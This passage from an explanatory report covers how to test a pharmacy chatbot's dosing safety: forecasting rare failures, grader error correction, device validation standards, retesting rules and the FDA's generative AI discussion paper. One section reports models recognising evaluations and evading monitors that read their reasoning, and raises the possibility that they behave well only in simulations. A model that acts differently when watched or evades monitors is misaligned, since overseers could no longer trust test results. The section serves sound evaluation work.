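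Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast broader kinds of behaviour. They begin with the probability that a given prompt produces a failure, written $q(x)$ in the formula for the failure rate. A prompt that passes a test may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing next time, and that number is more informative than the pass. They measure it for each test prompt, take the ten highest values and extend the trend to a larger number of prompts. If only one prompt in $n$ has a failure probability of $Q(n)$ or more, the method assumes that for large $n$

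$$-\ln Q(n) = c\,n^{-\beta},$$

where the ten highest values determine $c$ and $\beta$.

Suppose the chain measures 1,000 dosing questions and finds that the riskiest 1 percent each have at least a 1 in 10<sup>4</sup> chance of a dangerous answer, and the riskiest 0.1 percent at least a 1 in 10<sup>3</sup> chance. The exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3, as $n$ rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000. Under the formula, it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold rise. The riskiest question in 10,000 would get a dangerous answer about 1 time in 180, and the riskiest in a million about 1 time in 18.

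To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used a small part of the set to forecast the riskiest requests. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72 percent were, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. Most of these large misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. Forecasts that are too low are the worse mistake for safety, and the method made them 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method.

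Most of these experiments used the model's token probabilities to quickly calculate the chance of one specific harmful sentence. Answers that give a dangerous dose can take many forms, so the chain would have to run each question repeatedly and count the failures. In a smaller experiment of that kind, the forecasts were right 75 percent of the time about whether the riskiest prompt would fail in more than half its runs. But measuring a 1 in 10,000 chance takes tens of thousands of runs of a single question.

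The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test, and the paper did not study what happens when real users ask different kinds of questions from those tested. A forecast based on employees' questions therefore has the same flaw as a bound based on them. Such a forecast is better evidence that the chain needs another precaution than that its failure rate is low.

### Testing the configuration that customers use

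Engineers often prefer to test through the developer interface, which lets their software send questions straight to the model. This is faster than using the chain's website, but it can bypass parts of the system that customers use, such as the dose filter.

A dispute about whether test cases represented real use followed an autumn 2026 test of seven AI services on questions about the American midterm elections. Gardner (2026) reports the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, written for Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit that commissioned the test. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were inaccurate or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. A smaller share, 5.9 percent, could have led someone to miss a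 deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web interface. A second test on the version voters use is the right response to this objection, but how much it shows depends on how many answers it checks. If one in three answers fails, a check of 50 answers would have a margin of error of about ±13 percentage points.

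The pharmacy chain could make the same objection if a customer's expert tested the bare model, which no customer ever used. But the chain would face that objection itself if it tested with the dose filter and ran the website without it. The safest course is to test through the public website and save the model version, instructions, leaflets, filter and settings with each result. If that is too slow for 150,000 conversations, the chain can run most of them through the developer interface and repeat a few thousand, chosen at random, on the website.

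Whether tests represent real use also depends on the model's settings. Many current models can be set to reason more or less before they answer. OpenAI ran the safety tests for its August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 at their lowest reasoning settings, because those account for the vast majority of use. A pharmacy chain that tested at a high setting and then lowered it to save money would have tested a different product from the one it deployed.

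For the voting test, the testers copied questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. This is better than inventing questions, but people may write more to a chatbot than they type into a search box, and they ask follow-up questions. Results also varied by language, with 32 percent of Spanish voting questions getting a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English. A pharmacy chain with Spanish-speaking customers should therefore test Spanish questions as a separate stratum.

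Two tests may also define failure differently. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, described a September study that found nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting incomplete or outdated. The figure fell to 13.9 percent in October, but it no longer counted answers that were merely incomplete, so the drop is not evidence that the chatbots improved.

### Models that recognise a test

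Even a test with the right questions and configuration can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported in October 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of this awareness in 41.1 percent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

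OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the model's safety tests, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gave more signs than the previous version of knowing it was under evaluation (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. That may be a real improvement, but a model that recognises simulations more often could get the same result by behaving better only in simulations.

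OpenAI had already qualified an earlier result for this reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model never went beyond its authorised target in a new test, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

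This is probably a smaller problem for the pharmacy chain. When a model recommends a dangerous dose, it has usually made a mistake, and recognizing a test isn't enough to prevent one. But the model might reason more carefully about an exam-style question, such as "State the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen for an adult", than about a customer's rambling account of a headache.

One remedy is to give the new model recorded requests from real users and grade its responses. These requests contain fewer signs that the model is being tested, and a random sample of them has the right mix of uses without reweighting. OpenAI ran a simulation of this kind on 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many higher-severity warnings as the earlier model.

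The chain could do the same before an update. It would draw a random sample of June's conversations, remove personal details, let the new version answer each customer's last question and have pharmacists grade the answers. The method works less well for long conversations, because the customer was replying to the old version and may refer to something the new one would never have written. It also misses people who gave up on the chatbot. Before the first launch, the chain would have to use a pilot or transcripts of calls to its pharmacists.

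The chain can also use past traffic to check its invented questions. The chatbot might fail on 1 in 2,000 real questions about adult doses but only 1 in 10,000 invented ones. If both samples are large enough to trust the difference, the invented questions are either too easy or too obviously a test, and the chain should base its claim on the higher failure rate.

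## Errors made in grading the outputs

A test with enough runs and the right questions can still produce a wrong failure rate if the grader, the person or model that decides whether each answer states a dangerous dose, makes mistakes. Having pharmacists read every answer in a large test would cost too much, so the pharmacy chain will probably give most of the grading to a second language model, a practice researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". Both kinds of grader make mistakes, and when failures are rare, even a small share of mistakes can badly distort the measured rate.

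### Sensitivity and specificity

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe answers that it correctly passes. Suppose the chatbot's true failure rate is 0.1 percent, and the model grader has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent. On average, 100,000 answers would divide like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
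|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe answers | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All answers | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The grader flags 1.089 percent of the answers, almost eleven times the true failure rate, and only about 8 percent of its flags are real failures. This happens because it wrongly flags 1 in 100 safe answers, and there are 999 safe answers for every dangerous one. If the chain used the flagged rate as its failure rate, it would report 10,890 dangerous doses a month instead of the actual 1,000.

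Missed failures matter most when a test appears to find no failures. If pharmacists check every answer the grader flags and confirm no failures, a grader with 90 percent sensitivity has in effect tested only 90 percent of the answers. The chain would then need about 166,400 runs instead of 149,786 to support its limit of 1 in 50,000. This assumes that the grader misses failures at random. If it misses every overdose stated in teaspoons, more runs won't reveal them.

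### Correcting the flagged rate

A chain that knows its grader's sensitivity and specificity can work back from the flagged rate to the true one. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders:

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

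In the example, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.00089 / 0.89, which equals the true rate of 0.1 percent.

If the specificity is really 99 percent but the chain assumes 98.5 percent, the corrected failure rate becomes −0.46 percent, which is impossible. A smaller mistake is more dangerous because nobody would notice it. With an assumed specificity of 98.95 percent, the formula gives 0.044 percent, less than half the true rate. A mistake about sensitivity has much less effect here. If the chain assumed 80 percent instead of 90, the formula would give 0.113 percent.

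The grader therefore needs its own validation record, showing how the chain measured both numbers and the uncertainty in each. An expert witness will also need that record, because a court can ask for a method's known error rate.

Measuring specificity precisely enough can take more human grading than the model grader saves. To estimate the failure rate to within 0.05 percentage points, the chain would need pharmacists to grade about 190,000 safe answers just to calibrate the model. They could reach the same precision by grading about 15,000 of the chatbot's answers directly. Lee and colleagues derive a general condition for when corrected model grades are better than human grades alone. In this example, the model would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 1 in 1,400 safe answers. None of the seven models they tested on comparisons between chatbots met the condition, although one did on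 an easier benchmark.

It would be cheaper for the chain to have pharmacists read every flagged answer. At a minute each, 1,089 answers take about 18 hours. This review removes the false alarms, so specificity no longer affects the estimate. The chain then divides the 90 confirmed failures by the grader's sensitivity, which at 90 percent gives a total of 100. It can measure sensitivity by planting known failures. If the grader catches 270 of 300 planted overdoses, its sensitivity is probably between 86 and 93 percent, which puts the total between 97 and 105 before allowing for ordinary sampling error. The planted overdoses have to resemble real ones, or the grader may catch them more easily than it catches real ones.

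### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced another way to combine many cheap grades with a few expensive ones. The model grades everything, people grade a small random sample as well, and the difference between the two on that sample corrects the model's total. If $\bar g$ is the model's flagged rate on the large set, and $h_j$ and $g_j$ are the human and model grades of answer $j$ in the sample of $L$ answers (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), the simplest version is

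$$\text{failure rate} = \bar g + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}(h_j - g_j).$$

Suppose pharmacists grade 10,000 answers and find 10 failures, while the model flagged 109 in the same sample. The model overstated the failure rate by 0.99 percentage points, so the chain subtracts 0.99 from 1.089 and gets 0.099 percent.

The method works however inaccurate the model is, but it assumes that the human grades are right and that the sample comes from the same population as the rest of the answers. Lee and colleagues show that the method becomes biased if the failure rate differs between the sample and the rest, for example because the pharmacists graded answers from March and the model graded answers from June. The Rogan–Gladen formula still works despite that difference, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

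Grading errors may change when the chatbot changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a grader by adding its sensitivity and specificity and subtracting 1, so a useless grader scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. In one comparison, using a single calibration for two models led to the confident conclusion that the better model was worse. Pharmacists should therefore grade a fresh sample when the developer updates the chatbot's model.

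A poor grader also adds little information. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that gives the model's grades less weight when they are less reliable, so the estimate need not be less precise than one from human grades alone. With the grader in the example, 100,000 model grades would improve the estimate about as much as 700 extra pharmacist grades. If the grader's specificity were 99.99 percent, they would improve it about as much as 28,000 extra pharmacist grades.

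### Certifying a failure rate with an imperfect grader

The chain may only need to show that its failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this that uses a small set of human grades and a large set of model grades. The test converts the limit into a maximum share of outputs that the grading model can flag as failures, then lowers that maximum to allow for uncertainty in both sets.

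Suppose the limit is 0.2 percent, which corresponds to a flagged rate of 1.178 percent. If the chain knew the grader's error rates exactly, the chatbot would pass at 95 percent confidence with a flagged rate below about 1.12 percent, so its rate of 1.089 percent would pass. But if the chain has to estimate the error rates from the 10,000 answers that pharmacists graded, the threshold drops to about 1.00 percent and the chatbot fails. It would have passed on the pharmacists' grades alone, because 10 failures in 10,000 answers put the upper confidence bound at 0.17 percent. Feng and colleagues work out which graders make their test more powerful than human grades alone, and this grader doesn't qualify. They illustrate the method with a limit of 25 percent, where false alarms matter much less.

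*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers at University College London and Google DeepMind, estimates the failure rate and the grader's error rates together. It restricts each error rate to a range that the human grades support. In experiments on toxic comments and unsafe replies, this reduced the mean squared error of the estimate by up to about 9 percent. Also grouping answers by the grader's confidence increased the reduction to as much as roughly 30 percent, with the largest gains when human grades were scarce.

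The estimate can be biased if those ranges are wrong. Shen and colleagues prove that when failures are rare, as in the pharmacy example, mistakes about the false-alarm rate cause most of the bias. Their method makes better use of a few hundred human grades, but it can't correct for a grader whose false alarms outnumber real failures eleven to one. For a dosing test, having pharmacists review every flagged output is also much easier to explain to a jury.

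### How well model graders agree with experts

Studies usually report how often a model and an expert give the same grade. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found agreement of 66 to 96 percent across 13 studies, with a median of 83 percent. Agreement rates are a poor measure of how well a grader catches rare failures. In the example, a grader that passed every answer would catch no failures but would agree with pharmacists who made no errors 99.9 percent of the time, while the grader that catches 90 percent of failures would agree with them only 99 percent.

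Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is 0 for the useless grader and about 0.15 for the other. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model graders and found that 85 percent agreement on a popular benchmark meant a kappa of only about 0.48. Kappa still combines two kinds of mistake, passing bad outputs and failing good ones, so the chain should report sensitivity and specificity separately.

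*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) measured the sensitivity and specificity of GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, in grading whether medical answers were overconfident. Three physicians graded 66 of the same answers without seeing the model's grades. The model flagged all six answers that most of the physicians called unsafe, but its specificity was 55 percent, and about four in five of its flags were false alarms. With only six unsafe answers, the true sensitivity could be as low as 61 percent.

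The choice of grader also changed the study's main result. A prompt that told chatbots to check whether they had enough evidence seemed to reduce unsafe answers by 24.7 percentage points, but the reduction was only 13.1 points when a different model graded the same answers. In a separate review of disputed grades, two physicians agreed with the second model in all 46 cases they could judge.

Model graders are much better at answering narrow questions than at noticing what an answer leaves out. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a grader with explicit criteria for answers to surgical patients' questions agreed with physicians 93.1 percent of the time (kappa 0.85). *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) reports that clinicians would still have to read more than 90 percent of all medical answers to catch 90 percent of the incomplete ones. A grader should therefore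 be more reliable at checking whether a stated dose exceeds the label's maximum than at noticing a missing warning about kidney disease. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a grader against physicians separately for each criterion.

Extra medical training doesn't guarantee that a model grades better. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted 416 errors in records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks, such as ordering medicines, and asked six models to find them. MedGemma, which has extra medical training, was the only one to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. Graders that saw only the final answer wrongly flagged 56 percent of the correct records, and were much more accurate when they also saw the agent's actions and the patient data. The pharmacy's grader should therefore see the whole conversation and the medicine's label.

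Ghafouri caught 97 percent of the planted errors by combining model graders with a checker that applied fixed rules. The chain could build a similar checker to compare each stated dose with the label. But if the checker used the same table of maximum doses as the chatbot's filter, an error in the table that let a dose past the filter would also let it past the checker. The checker therefore needs a separately prepared table.

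### Biases of model graders

Recent evidence conflicts on whether model graders prefer longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between length and verdict in any of their 21 models, while *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found a bias related to length in all five of the 2026 language models it tested. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. The chain can test its own grader by adding polite filler to outputs known to be failures and checking whether the grader still flags them.

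A grader may also favour its own style. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports that most models favoured answers from related models more than human graders did. However, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues' *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) found no systematic self-preference in three leading models. In Pakull, Warmer and colleagues' *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (2026), six models compared summaries written by people and by models, and all six tended to prefer the models' summaries. Using a grader from a different developer is a sensible precaution, but the chain still has to measure how many failures that grader misses.

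Some graders prefer whichever answer they see first. This position bias doesn't matter if they grade one answer at a time, but research on it shows that consistency is poor evidence of accuracy. Two of the models that Norman and colleagues tested had a strong position bias even though they gave nearly the same verdicts each time the test was repeated.

### Disagreement between experts

All of these measurements treat the experts as correct, but experts also disagree with each other. Physicians in the study by Buckley and colleagues agreed on 67 to 95 percent of grades, depending on the task. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), three people graded the same 50 answers and accepted 52, 54 and 70 percent. All four model graders were more lenient than the strictest person, but in *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of models was stricter than clinicians about safety. Given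 both results, the chain can't assume that a model grader errs on the safe side.

A small error rate has the same effect in human graders as in a model grader. If the true failure rate is 0.1 percent and pharmacists wrongly call 1 in 1,000 safe answers dangerous, the measured rate will be roughly double that. A second pharmacist should therefore check every answer marked as a failure and a random sample of those marked as passes. As Klie and colleagues point out, agreement doesn't prove that graders are right, because two people can misread the label in the same way.

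### Recording the rubric, the blinding and the adjudication

A rubric is the written set of rules that graders follow. It can start with the chain's definition of a dangerous dose, but pharmacists will soon see answers that the definition doesn't clearly cover. For example, the chatbot might write "take two tablets, and two more if the pain continues" without saying how long to wait. The chain should add a rule for grading such answers, with examples, then date each change to the rubric and regrade any earlier answers it affects.

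Graders should not know which version of the chatbot wrote an answer or how anyone else graded it. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), a clinician reviewed patients' cases while looking at the AI system's findings. The system appeared to catch all 206 patients with significant problems, but according to the paper, seeing its output first probably inflated the agreement. *SARSteer* (2025) hid both the model's identity and the model grader's label from the people who checked 500 answers. It published all four counts needed to calculate the grader's sensitivity and specificity: 271 answers that both called safe, 183 that both called unsafe, 43 false alarms and 3 misses.

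When two pharmacists disagree, a third should decide, a step called adjudication. The chain should keep both original grades and the final one, with a short reason. It also needs a rule for answers that nobody can grade. The physicians in Afrasyab's review of disputed grades set aside 21 of 90 answers as cut off or impossible to judge, and both model graders had called a disproportionate number of those unsafe. Leaving such answers out may make the chain's failure rate look too low, so it should also report the rate with all of them counted as failures.

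The chain should keep the work of any grader it excludes. Afrasyab excluded one physician's grades from that review because the physician had called 87.8 percent of the answers unsafe, compared with 5.8 percent in an earlier set, and had given nearly identical reasons for 79 of the 90. Afrasyab kept the excluded sheet and explained the decision. If the chain deleted a strict pharmacist's grades without an explanation, the customer's lawyer could argue that it did so to avoid counting failures.

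## What medical device validation requires

Even a perfect grader can only check answers the chatbot has already given, and the next customer may act on a new answer before any pharmacist reads it. Makers of medical devices have long had a similar problem. A company that seals surgical instruments in sterile pouches can't test a seal's strength without tearing the pouch open, so it has to sell pouches with untested seals.

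Since February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required medical device makers to follow ISO 13485, the international standard for their quality systems. Under clause 7.5.6, a manufacturer must validate a production process if it cannot or does not verify the output afterwards, and faults would therefore appear only once the product is in use. The manufacturer must write down its methods and acceptance criteria, qualify its equipment and staff, justify its sample sizes where it uses statistics, and decide which changes will require a new validation. The FDA's earlier regulation had a similar rule, and most European and British device makers also follow ISO 13485.

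The pharmacy chatbot may not be a medical device in law, since that depends on its intended use. If it were, the clause on validating a product's design would probably fit it better than clause 7.5.6, which covers production. The chain could therefore argue that clause 7.5.6 does not apply. The customer's expert could still describe device validation as what careful firms do when they can't inspect every output, and a jury could give that some weight.

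### Installation, operational and performance qualification

Device makers usually validate a process in three stages.

| Stage | Machine that seals sterile pouches | Pharmacy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Installation qualification: the equipment is the right one and correctly set up | Model number, power supply, calibrated sensors | Model version, instructions, leaflets, dose table, temperature setting |
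| Operational qualification: it works at the limits of its settings | Hottest and coolest settings, shortest sealing time | Longest conversation allowed, heaviest traffic, dose filter slow or offline |
| Performance qualification: it keeps working in ordinary use | Several production runs with the usual staff, who tear open a sample of pouches | A random sample of realistic conversations through the public website, over several days |

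Installation qualification can catch simple mistakes, such as a website that still uses last year's leaflets. If the developer of a rented model can replace it without changing its name, the chain doesn't know what it has installed and can't complete this stage, so it should ask for a fixed version.

Operational qualification might show that the dose filter times out in heavy traffic and the chatbot then sends its answers unchecked. The chain could fix this by withholding any answer the filter has not checked. An engineer can find the limits of a sealing machine by varying its temperature, pressure and time, but no setting covers all the ways a parent might phrase a question, so the chain has to add red teaming at this stage.

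For performance qualification, the chain would set a sampling plan and a failure limit before testing. It should run the test at both busy and quiet hours, because the number of requests the developer processes together can change the model's answers.

The validation file contains the signed plan, the results, any departures from the plan and the approval to launch. Its dates and signatures can prove that the chain set its criteria before it saw the results. A complete file is still weak evidence if the test questions were too easy.

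### The risk file

The risk-management standard ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer to trace how each hazard could lead to harm and to keep the analysis in a risk management file. An entry for the pharmacy chatbot might read:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Wrong information about a dose |
| Sequence of events | A parent asks about drops for an infant, the chatbot gives the dose for a weaker syrup, the filter misses it and the parent measures it out |
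| Harm | Liver damage from too much paracetamol |
| Control | The chatbot sends every question about an infant to a pharmacist |
| Residual risk | The chatbot doesn't always recognise that the patient is an infant |

In this standard, risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability. A manufacturer can estimate that probability by multiplying the chance that the dangerous situation arises by the chance that it then causes harm. The filtered chatbot states a dangerous dose in 1 conversation in 50,000, and on the earlier assumptions 1 in 100 of those conversations injures someone, which gives 1 injury in 5 million conversations.

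Half of the chatbot's 240 failures a year came from questions about infants. If it recognised 95 percent of the conversations that would have produced those failures and passed them to a pharmacist, failures on these questions would fall from 120 to 6 a year. The manufacturer also has to consider whether a control creates new risks. Here, a parent might ask at midnight, when no pharmacist is available, and guess the dose.

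The standard ranks controls in order of preference: safer design, then protective measures such as the filter, then warnings. A line under every answer telling customers to ask a pharmacist is a warning, so it is the weakest control in the file.

EU device law is stricter than the cost comparison in the Hand formula. It requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, and that rule doesn't mention cost. If the chatbot were a device in the EU, the chain would find it harder to justify rejecting the $3 million pharmacist review.

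### Retesting until a sample passes

An employee may be tempted to rerun a test that the chatbot fails. A judge considered the same temptation at drug companies in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, a 1993 decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey. The FDA had accused Barr, a generic drug maker, of poor manufacturing and testing practices, including releasing batches after failed tests.

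The government argued that a batch fails if it has even one result outside the limits that nobody can invalidate. Barr replied that a first bad result is not a failure until further tests confirm it. Judge Alfred Wolin accepted neither position. He thought it extreme to reject a batch for one bad tablet in a million, but he also held that a company can't respond to a bad result mainly by testing again.

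The company must first investigate whether the cause was a laboratory error, a mistake by a worker or machine in production, or a fault in the process itself. The analyst and a supervisor check the notebook, calculations and instrument, and keep a written record. If it was a laboratory error, a limited retest replaces the bad result. If they can't find the cause, more extensive retesting is acceptable. If the product really is bad, Wolin wrote, "additional testing alone cannot infuse the product with quality".

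The company also needs to set a stopping point for retesting in advance. Wolin left the number of retests to scientific judgement, but a footnote based on an inspector's testimony suggests that five passes out of six would not overcome a bad result, while seven out of eight possibly would. Torbeck's *Out-of-Specification Sample-Size Confusion*, a statistician's column on retesting, concludes that seven out of eight may be as good a rule as any.

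Dismissing a failed test because seven retests passed would be a poor rule for a chatbot. When a laboratory measures the strength of a ground-up sample twice, the results should agree, so a difference suggests a measurement error. When a chatbot answers a question twice, a customer could have received either answer. If it gives a dangerous answer to a question 5 percent of the time, the seven answers after a bad one would all be safe 70 percent of the time, and a tester following the rule would usually dismiss a real fault.

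A content uniformity test, which checks whether individual tablets contain the same amount of the drug, is the closer comparison. Wolin noted that passing and failing results in this test can both be correct, and that a few passing retests don't prove the batch is uniform.

He was also wary of averages. If the acceptable range is 90 to 110 and three results are 89, 89 and 92, the average of 90 passes although two results failed. He required more testing in such a case, and he barred companies from averaging content uniformity results to reach a pass. The chain could make the same mistake by grading safety from 1 to 5. If nine answers are graded 5 and one dangerous answer is graded 1, the average is still a high 4.6.

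Repeating a whole test causes a similar problem. If a bad chatbot has a 5 percent chance of passing each time, and the chain runs the test ten times and keeps the best result, the chatbot has a 40 percent chance of passing.

The chain should therefore investigate and record the cause of a failure before rerunning anything. If the grader misread a safe answer, the chain can correct the grade. If the test used an old leaflet that was never on the website, it can void the result and repeat that conversation. Otherwise the failure counts, and the chain should keep every attempt in the file.

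*Barr* interpreted the rules for making drugs, so it doesn't bind a court in a negligence case about a chatbot. But it widely influenced laboratories. Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms* reports that the FDA put parts of the ruling into its guide for inspectors. A customer's lawyer could use the ruling to explain to a jury why a careful firm keeps its failed test results.

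### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use AI to produce text, images or other content. The paper's web page states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose or implement any policy change. It also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority for the approaches discussed. The paper therefore sets no standard that the pharmacy chain could have breached, but an expert could cite it as evidence of what regulators considered feasible at the time.

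*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, describes the FDA paper's framework for rating risk on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, from giving general information, through telling someone what to do and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting insulin ranks high, even though both only provide information. Software that prescribed antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection would rank below software that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

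The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive. Software for patients may rank higher than software for clinicians because patients are less able to notice an error. Sending people to hospital unnecessarily would count as a harm, as would failing to send people who need to go. Under this framework, the chatbot's answer about a dose is directive, and the consequences range from limited to severe depending on the medicine.

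In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the axes to probability and severity in ISO 14971, because a wrong output is more likely to cause harm when nobody checks it.

#### Benchmarking and clinical confirmation

The paper compares evaluating a device to training a doctor, who passes exams and then works under supervision. The first step, benchmarking, is large-scale testing outside clinical care. It would cover the finished device as patients use it, not just the underlying model. The FDA lists ten elements in four groups, and a manufacturer would choose those relevant to its device.

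| Group | What the tests would cover | Example for the pharmacy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within scope, admitting uncertainty | A parent mentions that a child has already swallowed ten tablets |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication | Converting a child's weight from pounds before working out a dose |
| Generalisability | Repeated runs, rewording, long conversations, different groups of patients | The same question with the brand name misspelled |
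| Agentic conduct | Planning, noticing errors in tools, asking a person before irreversible steps | Relevant only if the chatbot can take actions such as ordering refills |

The manufacturer would set its methods and acceptance criteria beforehand. The graders, including any language model used as a grader, would be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer.

The second step is clinical confirmation. The FDA describes five methods, in increasing order of rigour. The pharmacy chain could run the chatbot on old transcripts of calls to its pharmacists. In a shadow deployment, the chatbot would draft answers to live questions, but customers would see only the pharmacist's reply. Trained actors could play customers, or pharmacists could judge how the chatbot handled real cases. The most rigorous method is a prospective study, which follows people who use the device. The FDA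 suggests that not every device would need one.

Lenz observes that benchmarking and confirmation are essentially what device makers already call verification and validation, so the new names may confuse people. A more serious criticism is that the paper doesn't explain how a manufacturer should turn a device's intended use into design requirements, which would then determine the acceptance criteria. The FDA also asks for advice on sample sizes. The pharmacy chain would have to work out both its design requirements and its sample sizes before its benchmark results meant much.

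#### Less certainty before release in exchange for monitoring

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before it goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. The manufacturer might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of real outputs and watch for declining performance. Innolitics, which sells help with this kind of testing, strongly supports this trade, arguing that a study before release measures only one version on one group of people, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

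Monitoring produces better evidence about real customers, but those customers bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. If the chatbot failed in 1 conversation in 10,000 and pharmacists reviewed a random 1 percent of the month's conversations, they would find one failure on average, with a 37 percent chance of finding none. Meanwhile, customers would have received about 100 dangerous doses. Accepting this risk is easier to defend if the chain starts with a small share of its customers.

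#### Foundation-model master files

Many devices would use a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company built. The FDA suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily submit a master file of confidential information to the agency, such as the sources of the model's training data, its known failures in health care and a commitment to give notice of updates. Device makers could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. A lawyer quoted in MedTech Dive, a trade publication, compares this to a capsule manufacturer giving the FDA a recipe that it won't share with drug companies.

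The file would not authorise the model for any use, and developers may have little reason to submit one. It would also be of limited use to the pharmacy chain in court, because a file the chain has never seen can't prove that the chain chose the model carefully. The chain would do better to sign a contract that requires the developer to disclose known failures and upcoming changes.

### Disagreements among the comments

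The FDA accepted comments until October 19, 2026, and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two axes to decide how much evidence a device needs, but not to create new legal classes. The Chamber worries that small differences in how a company describes its device could have large regulatory consequences, and that companies would then design devices to fit the categories rather than to address the risks.

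The Chamber also objects to treating software as riskier merely because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that collects information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change in medication. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't support treating the pharmacy chatbot as less risky, because customers may take a dose within minutes and without a clinician's review.

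The Chamber prefers tests of specific tasks to the FDA's broader notion of competence, which could suggest that a system has general, humanlike ability. The narrower tests are also more useful for judging negligence. In a case about a dose of ibuprofen, for example, the jury needs to know how well the system handles ibuprofen doses rather than how much it knows about medicine in general.

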